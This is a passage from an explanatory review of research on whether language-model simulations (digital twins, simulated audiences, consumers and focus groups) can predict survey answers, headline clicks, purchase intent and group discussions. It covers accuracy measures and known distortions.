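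The second is stereotyping. The twins' answers were even closer to those of a model given only the demographic facts, at a distance of 0.13. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, which carries the publisher's news release, gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman rather than an individual one. These distances exaggerate the problem somewhat, because people are inconsistent and models much less so. In Toubia and colleagues' data, people's second answers were about 0.18 away from their first ones, though this was measured on a different set of questions. A perfect twin's answers would also differ somewhat from its person's, but they would not be this close to those of the model given only demographic facts.

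The third is representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. A company that tests a product on twins would therefore predict its poorer customers' reactions less accurately.

Fourth, the twins leaned towards certain opinions. Their answers expressed more trust in other people than the participants' did, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of algorithms that screen job applicants. They also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. Many of these errors resemble the positivity bias of other simulated audiences, but the twins also gave lower creativity ratings to ideas labelled as coming from humans.

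The fifth distortion, hyper-rationality, had already appeared in Toubia and colleagues' first tests. One question described a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it but prevents a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. In another experiment, people saw a high or a low number before estimating how many African countries are in the United Nations, and their estimates shifted up or down accordingly. Almost all the twins gave the correct figure, 54, so the number they saw made almost no difference.

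Peng and colleagues found one exception, which involved the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed this effect strongly in a famous published experiment but not in an unpublished one, likely because the published experiment had contaminated the training data.

Much of the press coverage in September 2026 was negative. Gupta (2026) reported on the study for Science News under the headline *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*. Scimex reported that twins were only slightly more accurate than a generic chatbot persona, which is true, although the correlation more than doubled.

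### What a long record adds

Park and colleagues have since revised their paper and retitled it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. It now amounts to a reply, since it tests for the distortions that Peng and colleagues described. The new version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and adds the comparison that the yes-or-no example calls for:

| How the General Social Survey answers were predicted | Exact matches |
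|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographics are about one point more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closes two-thirds of the gap between that guess's accuracy and how consistently the person repeats their own answers. This gain is much larger than the one Peng and colleagues found.

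The scoring may account for some of the difference, since Park and colleagues count only exact matches here and partial credit makes all methods look more alike. In the revision, twins built from survey answers did as well on these questions as twins built from interviews, so the original paper's claim that interviews are better material than surveys can't explain the difference. A better model is not a sufficient explanation either, because the original paper already showed a large gain with an older model.

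The questions are probably the best explanation. The General Social Survey covers people's lives and settled opinions, which people also talk about in a two-hour interview. Peng and colleagues had objected in their preprint that nobody could tell how much the transcripts overlapped with the test. The revision removes duplicated questions and reports that the interviews contain explicit answers to about one in ten scored questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. An interview is much less likely to reveal whether someone would share a news article they have never seen.

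Park and colleagues' economic games support this. Participants decided how to split or invest real money, and the researchers measured how far each prediction was from the real choice on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice every time, so the long record did not improve the predictions. There were only five games, but they involved the same people, records and model as the survey questions, so none of those can explain the difference between the game and survey results.

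The longer record also reduced most of the distortions. With demographics alone, the simulation agreed with a generic one more often (75%) than with the actual person (61%), as Peng and colleagues had found. With the interview and survey, it agreed with the person more often (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). Across eight measures, distortion typically fell by about half, and none of the distortions disappeared. Hyper-rationality did not shrink at all, so it seems to be the distortion that more information about the person is least likely to fix.

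The simulations also still exaggerated treatment effects. In five experiments, simulations from demographics overstated the effect by a median factor of 8.2, and those from the full record by 4.9. The number of participants a study needs falls with the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who planned a study with twins that overstated the effect 4.9 times would recruit a sample about 24 times too small.

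Peng and colleagues report that Simile, a startup based on the interview study, has raised $100 million. Buyers of twins may not need such long records. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three-quarters of the gain over demographics. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

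Researchers who want twins without collecting any records can use *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026), which runs on *Twin-2K-500* by default. But they may not be able to tell when the twins' answers are wrong. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both humans and twins. The effect among humans fell within the margin of error of the group's predictions in all five experiments, but the effect among twins did so in only two.

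## Messages and headlines: which version people respond to

Even digital twins built from a full record overstated the effects of experiments almost fivefold. This is a serious flaw for testing messages, because a campaign choosing between two leaflets, or an editor between two headlines, mostly wants to know how much better one version would do than the other.

Small errors on each version can add up to a large error in that difference. Suppose 50% of people support a policy without reading a leaflet about it, and 52% support it after reading one. A simulator that estimates 49% and 55% is within three points on both figures, which would be respectable for a poll, but it puts the leaflet's effect at six points instead of two. A simulator that estimates 51% both times is within one point on both figures and finds no effect at all. The title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs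 can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the same point.

### Seventy survey experiments

The best-known evidence that models can predict such effects is a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. They had GPT-4 answer as hypothetical Americans who had seen one group's text, then as Americans who had seen another group's text. The difference between the two average answers was the predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters.

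A correlation of 0.85 means that the predictions account for about 72% of the variation in the real effects (0.85² ≈ 0.72). But correlation ignores scale, so it would be the same if every prediction were ten times as large. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), reports that the predictions systematically overestimated effect sizes. In a commentary on the paper, Bickley (2026) says the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones.

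Memorization does not seem to explain the result, because the correlations stayed high for studies that were not yet public at GPT-4's training cutoff. However, the correlation pools effects from 70 different experiments. A model could score well just by separating the kinds of experiment that change answers a lot from the kinds that hardly change them, which would not help anyone rank five versions of one leaflet.

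Megastudies, which test many interventions against the same outcome, come closer to that task. The published version adds 15 of them, with 606 effects. Correlations were lower for these studies but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley reports that combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than either alone, which suggests that their errors partly differ. He also notes that accuracy was somewhat better for white and Republican samples. Models did worst on Republicans in the opinion polls, so a model that misjudges a group's opinions may still predict how much a message changes them.

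*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2024 correlations were low for field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, and for interactions between a message and a demographic trait. An interaction is a difference between effects, for example when a leaflet persuades women more than men. GPT-4 also had trouble with interactions in the replications by Cui and colleagues, where it recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, according to *The AI interviewer*. Simulated audiences are therefore least reliable for deciding which message a campaign should send to which group.

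The method in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy. This does not necessarily contradict the finding about field experiments, because accuracy can be high even when correlation is low, as it was for the digital twins. The experiments came from the economics literature, so the training data may have included some of the results. Accuracy was lower on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

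### Changing one person's mind

A model may predict the average effect of a message without predicting whom it persuades. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recruited 391 people in the UK and asked for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts to decide football matches, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. On each topic, people rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three comments from a Reddit debating forum, and rated their agreement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

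The researchers then had six models simulate every participant. Each prompt contained the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and initial view, along with the same three comments. Five of the six models showed no statistically significant average bias, but a model with little average bias can still be wrong about individuals. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average bias, about 0.01 points, yet it missed the typical person's final view by 0.82 points. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest individual error, 0.64 points.

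Many people kept their original view after reading the comments, and those who changed it often moved a long way. The models changed their answers more often, but in smaller steps. They also gave too many neutral answers and, with a couple of exceptions, too few extreme ones.

Many small changes can add up to a large average, so this result can be consistent with the exaggerated effects in the survey experiments. If 20 people out of 100 each move two points towards a message, the average shift is 0.4 points. If 60 simulated people out of 100 each move one point, it is 0.6. In this study, too, the average size of the models' changes was slightly larger than people's. A campaign that looked only at the average would conclude that the message shifts most people slightly, when it actually persuades a few and has no effect on most.

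The models' rankings of the comments matched the participants' rankings no better than random ones would. Pohl and colleagues measured the match with Kendall's correlation, which compares the order of each pair of comments and runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The six models' averages were between −0.04 and 0.02. This is partly because people disagreed a lot about which comments were convincing, so no simulator could have matched all of them. But the models also consistently ranked certain comments higher, whichever person they were simulating. A campaign may therefore learn little more from ten simulated readers who agree on the strongest argument than from one.

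The wording of the question also affected how much the simulated participants' support changed. When the statement was that everyone should receive a basic income, Gemini 3 Flash's simulated participants lowered their support by 0.54 points after reading the comments. When the statement was the opposite, their support barely moved. Real participants lowered theirs by about the same amount under both wordings (0.43 and 0.36 points). Anyone testing a message on a simulated audience could also run the test with the question reversed, which costs almost nothing.

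Most of the models' success depended on knowing each person's initial view. When they had to guess it from the rest of the persona, all six got both the initial and the final views wrong. Removing the demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference. Pohl and colleagues warn that long simulations of online debates may therefore drift away from human behavior, since each round starts from the simulated views of the previous one.

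### Believing a claim and sharing it

Some messages aim to change whether people share a claim, as well as whether they believe it. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) used three surveys, two American and one South Korean, that had asked 1,571 people in total how accurate certain false claims were and whether they would share them. One such claim was that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. The researchers gave language models each person's demographics, attitudes and media habits, along with information about the people they talk to, and asked the models the same questions.

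| Correlation between believing and sharing | Health | Climate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Models | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

People's belief in a claim is related to whether they share it, but they often do one without the other. Someone may share a claim because it is funny or because it shows which side they are on. In the simulations, belief and sharing nearly always went together. A fact-check that made a false claim less believable would therefore probably seem to reduce sharing much more in a simulated audience than among real people.

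The profiles also predicted the models' answers much better than they predicted people's. A statistical model that used the profile to predict belief in the health claims explained 7% of the variation in people's answers and 83% in the simulated ones. Information about a person's social contacts helped predict people's answers in all three surveys but hardly mattered for the simulated answers, which depended mostly on attitudes such as trust in science.

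Some of this gap arises because Choi and colleagues averaged several models' answers for each profile, which removes random variation that a single person's answers still contain. Averaging raises correlations and makes answers easier to predict, so a single model might look more human. But averaging can't easily explain why the social contacts dropped out.

Even the human figures measure only what people said they would share, so researchers need records of behavior to test whether a simulated audience can predict what people do.

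### Headlines that people clicked

The news site Upworthy, known in the 2010s for headlines designed to attract clicks, tested several headlines for the same article by showing them to readers at random and counting the clicks. A public archive of these tests covers January 2013 to April 2015. Because the headlines were assigned at random, the groups of readers who saw each one were similar on average. If the picture and opening paragraph were also the same, any difference in clicks beyond chance must come from the headline.

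In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) used this archive to compare two ways of predicting the winner: asking a language model, and training a model on revealed preferences (the clicks from earlier tests). They trained on tests from before October 2014 and evaluated on later ones. From each later test with a statistically significant difference in clicks, they took the pair of headlines with the clearest difference, which gave them 2,892 pairs. Random guessing would be right on half of them.

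In one pair, 1.20% of the readers who saw the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" clicked on it, compared with 0.27% for "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" Jung and An chose this example because both of the prompted models in their main comparison picked the second headline and the trained model picked the first.

| Method | Pairs predicted correctly |
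|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompted | 62.8% |
| Word-frequency classifier, trained on clicks | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompted with ten solved pairs | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 72.1% |
| Sentence classifier, trained on clicks | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

The "8B" means the model has eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. With a prompt alone, it was barely more accurate than chance. Training on clicks raised its accuracy by 33 points and put it well ahead of Opus 5.5, a far more capable model. Even a version with 0.6 billion parameters beat Opus by 11 points after training, so model size was not the main problem.

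The two classifiers are much simpler than any language model. The word-frequency classifier gives each word and two-word phrase a weight according to how often it appeared in winning headlines, and adds up the weights. The sentence classifier represents a headline's meaning as a list of numbers, then weights those numbers and adds them up. Opus beat the word-frequency classifier by less than three points and lost to the sentence classifier by about the same margin. On a subset of 600 pairs, Jung and An gave Opus more time to reason and took the majority of five votes, but it only matched the sentence classifier. They also cite a study by Bojić and colleagues (2026) in which simulated personas predicted people's reactions to social media posts less accurately than a word-frequency classifier did.

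The comparison between Opus and the untrained 8B model is not quite fair, because Opus had to say which headline had won, while the 8B model had to say which it would click. But the 8B model reached only 57% on the question that Opus answered, so the wording explains little of the gap. The wording mattered more for other models. Role-play is the usual way to build a simulated audience, but Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and a chat version of the 8B model were 2.5 to 10.3 points less accurate when they answered as readers than when they predicted the winner.

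### How the training worked

The training prompt listed up to eight headlines from one test, labeled A, B, C and so on, with a question about which one readers had clicked the most. The model assigned a probability to each letter. The target probability for each headline was its click rate divided by the sum of the click rates of all the headlines listed, qⱼ = (cⱼ / nⱼ) / Σ(cₖ / nₖ), where cⱼ is the number of clicks on headline j and nⱼ is the number of times the site showed it. For two headlines with click rates of 3% and 1%, the targets are 75% and 25%.

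Training then adjusts the model to reduce the distance between the targets qⱼ and its own probabilities pⱼ, measured as Σ qⱼ log(qⱼ / pⱼ). In the example, the distance is zero if the model gives 75% and 25%, about 0.13 if it gives 50% to each, and about 0.55 if it gives 25% and 75%. The model therefore learns the most from confident mistakes. It also learns that a headline can win narrowly, which a list of winners and losers would not show.

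Jung and An also fitted the raw counts of views and clicks. Some articles attract readers under any headline, so this version gave each article its own term for general appeal, which kept the popularity of a subject from being attributed to the headline. It predicted 87.4% of pairs correctly, but the 0.9-point advantage could easily be due to chance. The exact objective apparently matters less than having the click data.

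Training takes a lot of data. The full training set contained about 7,500 sets of headlines. Accuracy fell to 84.5% with half of them and to 77.8% with a quarter, only a few points above the sentence classifier. A large publisher may have thousands of old tests, but a charity that sends five letters a year doesn't. Computing is a smaller obstacle, since training the 8B model took under an hour on one Apple M5 Max chip.

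The 86.5% also overstates how often an editor would find the best headline. It covers only pairs with a clear winner, and about a third of the later tests had no such pair. When the trained model had to pick the best headline from sets averaging about four, it succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of these failures don't matter much, because the top two headlines may have been almost equally good.

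Training helps with stated answers too. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies outside the training data, their strongest model's predictions were 36% better aligned with the distribution of people's answers.

### The question-mark mistake

Jung and An looked for the features that misled the prompted models, and the clearest was the question mark. In the real tests, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to headlines without one (a correlation of −0.17). The untrained 8B model favored them (+0.08), and still did when asked which headline had won. Opus slightly disfavored them (−0.07). After training on the clicks, the 8B model's correlation was −0.18, nearly the same as in the real tests.

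Random errors can't explain a reversed sign, because frequent blind guessing shrinks a model's correlation with any feature towards zero but doesn't favor question marks. Prompted models were right about some features. Headlines with numbers did win more often, and Opus gave this feature roughly the right weight.

The trained model learned to do more than avoid question marks. Jung and An removed every pair with a question headline from one version's training data, and that version was still just as accurate on pairs that contained one.

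They interpret the mistake as a case of stated preference. This is plausible, because readers may say they dislike clickbait and still click on it, and a model trained on human writing could reproduce what readers say. But the study didn't ask any readers, so its results show that the models' answers differ from clicks but don't show whether they match what people would have said. A survey using the same pairs of headlines could settle this, although the audience of 2013 to 2015 is no longer available.

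Revealed preferences aren't always a better guide than stated ones. A click shows that a headline attracted someone, but not whether they liked the article or learned anything from it. A charity that wanted to predict which letters raise money would need to train its model on donations, because clicks would only teach it which letters people open.

### Where training on behavior did not help

Jung and An repeated the comparison on three other kinds of behavior. In one, the models had to pick which of up to five Microsoft News articles a particular reader had clicked. Including the reader's previously clicked headlines in the prompt raised the accuracy of both Sonnet and the trained 8B model by about nine points. With that history included, Sonnet got 38.6% of 3,000 new lists right and the trained model 38.1%, so training gave no advantage.

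No method predicted watch time on short videos well. The task was to pick which of two videos a viewer had watched either to the end or for more than about 18 seconds. From captions alone, the trained model was right on 56% of pairs and Sonnet on 54%. Adding the viewer's history raised Sonnet's accuracy to 59% but barely changed the trained model's. Captions may contain too little information about whether a video is worth watching.

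On 200 new videos, the trained model could tell the most-liked from the least-liked 78% of the time when given the title and a description of four frames, compared with 58% for Sonnet. The platform's recommendation system determined who saw each video, so some of the likes may reflect the audience rather than the video, a problem the Upworthy tests don't have.

Training on behavior therefore seems to help more when the text itself drives the reaction than when the reaction depends on who the reader is or on information the model doesn't have. Likes on social media fit this pattern. In work by Singh and colleagues (2025) that Jung and An cite, GPT-4o identified which of two tweets from the same brand got more likes 60 to 62% of the time, and a smaller model trained on likes did so 76 to 81% of the time.

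### Panels of readers and the size of the effect

Adding more kinds of reader to a simulated audience does not always improve its predictions. Jung and An report that a panel of ten personas in Maiorano's (2026) *Do synthetic personas predict real audience response?* ranked the Upworthy headlines less accurately than a single prompt describing a generic reader. Invented personas may add differences of opinion that are unrelated to the real audience. Jung and An's own mixture of eight personas did better, getting 71% of the 600-pair subset right, about the same as Opus. But a model had written those personas from the winning headlines in the training data, and the researchers had weighted them to fit past results.

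*Statistical foundations of LLM-based A/B testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), which Jung and An cite, reports that a model's raw outputs recovered only 39% of the Upworthy effect. In the survey experiments, by contrast, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Feroz and Kunst (2026) found exaggeration with headlines too, when they studied whether rewriting them made people more receptive to news from the other political side.

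The type of outcome may explain the difference. Survey experiments record what people say right after reading a message, and a model that recognizes the message's purpose can easily exaggerate the expected response. When the outcome is clicks, a prompted model often picks the wrong headline, and these mistakes cancel some of its correct predictions, so the average predicted effect is too small. Whatever the cause, no single adjustment will work everywhere. Halving the predictions would improve them for the survey experiments but make them worse for Upworthy. Researchers need some human results from the same kind of test before they can correct the predictions statistically.

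Advertisers sometimes try to correct the predictions by changing the prompt instead. In *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026), Choi, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, simulate 974,423 views of a Google ad for a jelly product by five groups of shoppers. The best prompt told the model that most people ignore ads, and that younger adults ignore them much more than older adults do. With this prompt, the model's predictions were off by about 25 clicks per group per day, compared with a real average of about 100. The errors were more than four times as large with a prompt that gave a typical click rate and added each persona's personality and occupation.

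The successful hint contained much of the answer, though. The two groups aged 45 and over clicked at least twice as often as any younger group. The researchers also compared the prompts on the same campaign, so the best prompt may have won partly by luck. An advertiser with a new product would have to choose the hint before seeing any clicks.

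## Product concepts and focus groups

To decide whether to make a new toothpaste, a company usually shows consumers a short description of it, called a product concept, and asks how likely they would be to buy it on a scale from 1 to 5. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated consumers give answers similar to those of real consumers. The researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy.

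The study used 57 surveys about hypothetical personal-care products, each with 150 to 400 American participants, 9,300 in total. For each participant, the researchers wrote a persona with the same age, gender and region, plus income and ethnicity when those were known. OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then answered as that persona after seeing the slide that presented the product. Companies rarely publish such surveys, so the models are unlikely to have learned the results in training.

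### Why direct ratings bunch in the middle

When the researchers asked for a number, both models usually answered 3, sometimes 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5. Most people answered 4 or 5. GPT-4o's average was 2.96, about one point below the human average of 4.0, so the simulated audience was too negative here.

Maier and colleagues describe 3 as a "safe" answer. A single number also can't express mixed feelings, so a persona who likes the product but finds it expensive can give the same 3 as one who has no interest in it. Making the models' choices more random changed little, which suggests that they gave 3 most of the probability. Prompts that encouraged the models to use the top of the scale made the distributions slightly more realistic but worsened the ranking of the products.

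### Turning a written reaction into a rating

In the researchers' solution, semantic similarity rating, the model writes a short reaction to the product instead of giving a number. An embedding model then converts the reaction into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for five anchor sentences, one for each point on the scale. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the method compares the reaction with each anchor using cosine similarity, γ = (v · w) / (|v| |w|), where v and w are the two lists treated as vectors. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

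Suppose a simulated consumer writes, "I'd probably try it, but it sounds a bit expensive." The sentences and numbers in this example are invented.

| Rating | Anchor sentence | Similarity | Minus the lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I would never buy this. | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | I doubt I'd buy this. | 0.62 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 3 | I might or might not buy this. | 0.65 | 0.05 | 25% |
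| 4 | I'd probably buy this. | 0.68 | 0.08 | 40% |
| 5 | I'd definitely buy this. | 0.65 | 0.05 | 25% |

The similarities are close together because all five anchors are about buying the product. Dividing each one by their total would give every rating a probability between 19% and 21%, which would barely distinguish the ratings, so the method first subtracts the lowest similarity from each: pᵣ = (γᵣ − γₘᵢₙ) / Σ(γₖ − γₘᵢₙ). A rating of 4 then has a probability of 0.08 / 0.20 = 40%. The average rating is 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.8. Maier and colleagues did this with six sets of anchors, averaged the results for each reaction, and combined all the reactions to a product.

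The distributions became much more realistic. They were scored as 1 minus the largest gap between people and the simulation in the share of answers at or below any given rating. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.88 and Gemini's from 0.39 to 0.80.

However, some of this spread comes from the method itself. Even if every simulated consumer wrote the example sentence, the survey would show 10% twos, 25% threes, 40% fours and 25% fives. A realistic distribution is therefore weak evidence that simulated consumers disagree with one another as real ones do.

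*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) tested the conversion step separately on 69 cases. Similarity rating gave exactly the right number in 65 to 77% of them, while Claude and GPT-4o got 87% and 83% right when they rated the texts themselves. The models' ratings also had only about a quarter of the variance of the similarity ratings. The paper treats this lower variance as false precision, though the example above shows that similarity rating can also add variance. The wording of the anchors had the largest effect, with natural-sounding anchors 29 percentage points more accurate than formal ones.

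### What "90% of human test–retest reliability" means

Maier and colleagues report that their method achieves 90% of human test–retest reliability. The term "test–retest" is a little misleading, because nobody answered the survey twice. The researchers randomly split each survey's participants into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings across the 57 products, which shows how well one group of people predicts another. They then correlated the simulated averages with those of one human half. The 90% is the second correlation divided by the first, with both averaged over 2,000 random splits.

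GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.72. If the correlation between the two human halves were 0.80, the score would be 0.72 / 0.80 = 90%. The score can exceed 100% because chance affects who ends up in each half. In this example, a simulator that gave the true average for every product would have a correlation of √0.80 ≈ 0.89 with either half and would score 112%. A score of 90% therefore means the simulated panel predicted people's average ratings slightly less well than a new human panel of half the original size would have.

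The table shows this score for several versions of the test. In some, the models received a text description instead of the full slide.

| | Direct rating | Similarity rating | Similarity rating without demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, slide | 81.7% | 90.2% | not reported |
| GPT-4o, text | 89.6% | 82.5% | 47.4% |
| Gemini, slide | 80.2% | 90.6% | 15.5% |
| Gemini, text | 67.5% | 73.0% | 57.4% |

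With text alone, GPT-4o did better when it gave a number directly. Similarity rating always produced more realistic distributions, but a company that only wants to know which concept people prefer may not need it.

The 90% is probably somewhat inflated too, because the researchers tuned the anchors by hand on the same 57 surveys. When they tried a second question, about how relevant the concept was, with new anchors, Gemini scored 82% with similarity rating and 91% when it converted its own written reactions into numbers.

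A conventional statistical program, trained on half of the surveys for comparison, scored only 65%. But it used just the demographics and the product's category, price tier and source, not the descriptions. The simple classifiers that did well on the Upworthy headlines had the full text.

None of these scores measure actual purchases. People's stated intentions averaged 4 out of 5 for products that did not exist, and some of those people would surely not have bought them. The simulated averages differed more from product to product than the human ones did. Maier and colleagues interpret this as a sign that simulated consumers have less positivity bias than people, since they rated weak products lower. The models could also be exaggerating small differences, as they inflated effects in the survey experiments. We would need evidence beyond ratings, such as sales figures, to tell which explanation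 is right.

The results may not carry over to other kinds of products. The researchers suspect that the method works for oral care because people discuss these products so much online, and they don't expect it to work for products with little discussion in the training data.

### A realistic spread with a poor ranking

Removing the demographics from the prompt made the distributions more realistic, raising their match with people to 0.91 in all three versions. Gemini's average rating also came very close to the human average. But its ranking score with the slides fell from 90.6% to 15.5%, or to 50% with the best of the six anchor sets. Ranking scores fell in every version, though less with text descriptions.

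Simulator C in the charity example had the same problem. The average human ratings hardly differed between products, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 points, so a simulator that gives every product the same mix of fours and fives will match each survey well. A company that checked only the distributions would have picked the worst version in the table.

Maier and colleagues suggest that models without a detailed persona tend to rate everything highly and make too little use of the concept. But the demographics may also have improved the score for a reason unrelated to the products. Each survey had different participants, and the personas copied their ages and incomes. People with money problems said they were less likely to buy, and so did their simulated counterparts. A survey with many such participants would therefore have a lower average for both the real and simulated groups,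 whatever the product was. Testing every concept on the same personas would show how much of the score comes from the products.

### What a focus group is for

Ratings don't show why people dislike a product or what would change their minds. To find out, companies and political parties often use focus groups, in which typically six to ten people discuss a topic for up to two hours. According to *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026), parties can watch participants weigh arguments, pick up or reject one another's language, and work out what counts as common sense. A focus group can reveal an objection that nobody on the campaign had thought of, but it can't show how many voters hold a view, because it is small and its members are not a random sample. Real groups also have well-known problems, such as talkative members who dominate and quiet ones who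 go along with the majority.

Simulated consumers can give more detailed comments than real people do, but those details don't necessarily reflect what people care about. In the product surveys, people often wrote little more than "It's good", while the simulated consumers asked about side effects, doubted the price or, in one case, called a product "kinda bougie". *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey-takers who use chatbots to write their answers, asked how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical chatbot answer covered four themes, compared with one in the typical human answer, but the chatbot answers were more alike. About 30% of the human answers said the data should be deleted, compared with 11% of the chatbot answers.

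There is little evidence from real focus groups. *Focus Agent* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly compared five human groups, with 23 people in total, to groups simulated by ChatGPT. Both kinds discussed screen time and well-being, led by an AI moderator. The researchers counted 39 distinct opinions in the human groups and 47 in the simulated ones, including most of the 39. But the simulated groups repeated themselves more, and after several sessions they produced no new opinions, while the human groups were still adding them.

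This suggests that a simulated group can collect the common opinions on a familiar topic but is worse at finding unexpected ones. The evidence is weak because the study covered only five groups and one topic, and the researchers had to reconstruct one discussion from notes after a recording problem. Newer models might run out of ideas later than the 2024 version of ChatGPT did. Someone planning a real focus group could still use a simulated one to draft the questions, then spend the real session on what the simulation missed.

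### Do simulated people influence one another realistically?

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated 771 human groups from an earlier study of foreign policy, with one GPT-4o agent for each member. The groups had taken part in decision-making experiments rather than focus groups. In some groups the members were equals, and in others they advised a leader who made the decision. One task described the options for handling an epidemic in terms of either lives saved or lives lost, and both the human and the simulated groups took more risks when the wording was about losses. Across three tasks and two types of group, the simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons.

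This doesn't show that the discussions were realistic. In the original experiment, talking in a group did not significantly reduce the biases people showed when deciding alone, so a simulation could get the group results right without simulating any influence between members. The effect of describing losses instead of gains is also one of the most famous findings in psychology, so GPT-4o's training data very likely covered it.

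The simulated members also disagreed too little on two of the three tasks. One was about whether a military incident was deliberate. Zhu and colleagues describe transcripts in which the agents kept returning to the phrase "without further information" and agreed to be cautious. The simulation also did poorly at showing who responds to a treatment. When people decided alone, a personal trait changed the treatment's effect in six cases. The simulation reproduced none of these and produced eleven others that the human data did not support.

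*DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark of four-person discussions, found a bigger gap. In a subset of 39 groups, the average distance between members' private opinions rose by 0.02 among people and fell by 0.44 in the simulation. The simulation used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, so the size of the gap may be different for current models. This error is serious for a focus group because a moderator would see a consensus that real participants would not have reached.

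### Simulated interviewees

Interviewees have no other participants to agree with, but the results depend a lot on the interviewer. Some researchers and companies now use AI interviewers, which *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests on simulated interviewees. Each interviewee has a short persona, 200 invented memories and six traits, such as how much they talk and how willing they are to share sensitive information. When the interviewer asks a question, the program looks up the five most relevant memories and a language model uses them to write an answer.

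To validate this, the researchers had five AI interviewers question real and simulated people about weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of AI at work. This made 15 human studies of 30 people each, or 450 people in total. They compared the human and simulated studies on 12 measures, including how much relevant material the interviewer obtained and how many leading questions it asked. The average correlation between the two was 0.86.

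This is good evidence that the simulation can help developers choose an AI interviewer, but it doesn't show that simulated interviewees can predict what real ones will say, and Ivey and colleagues did not design them to do so. They took insights from published interview studies, gave six to each simulated participant as memories, and tested whether the interviewer could elicit them. A company that wants to learn something new about its customers doesn't yet have the insights to supply as memories. It also couldn't tell from the transcripts if the simulated answers differed from what real customers would say, because experienced researchers rated the simulated excerpts as no less realistic than the human ones.

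The correlations were weaker for participants' comfort (0.60) and overall experience (0.67), and the simulation underestimated both. Real and simulated people both complained when an interviewer kept repeating a question. But when a topic such as discrimination made real people uncomfortable, they often didn't say so until the survey afterwards. Simulated people tended to tell the interviewer, who then moved on. An AI interviewer may therefore seem better at respecting people's limits in the simulation than it will be with real people.

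### When a party may use simulated groups

*Fake Plastic Voters* gives political parties rules that depend on what they want to learn, how much harm a wrong answer could do, and how closely the simulation is based on data about real voters.

| Purpose | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Learning how opinions form in discussion | A human group, with AI only assisting |
| Comparing messages for internal brainstorming | Personas based on a prompt alone |
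| Comparing messages for limited, reversible decisions | Personas based on voter data, with a check against people |
| Choosing paid advertising or whom to target | A simulation calibrated with people, plus a test on real people |

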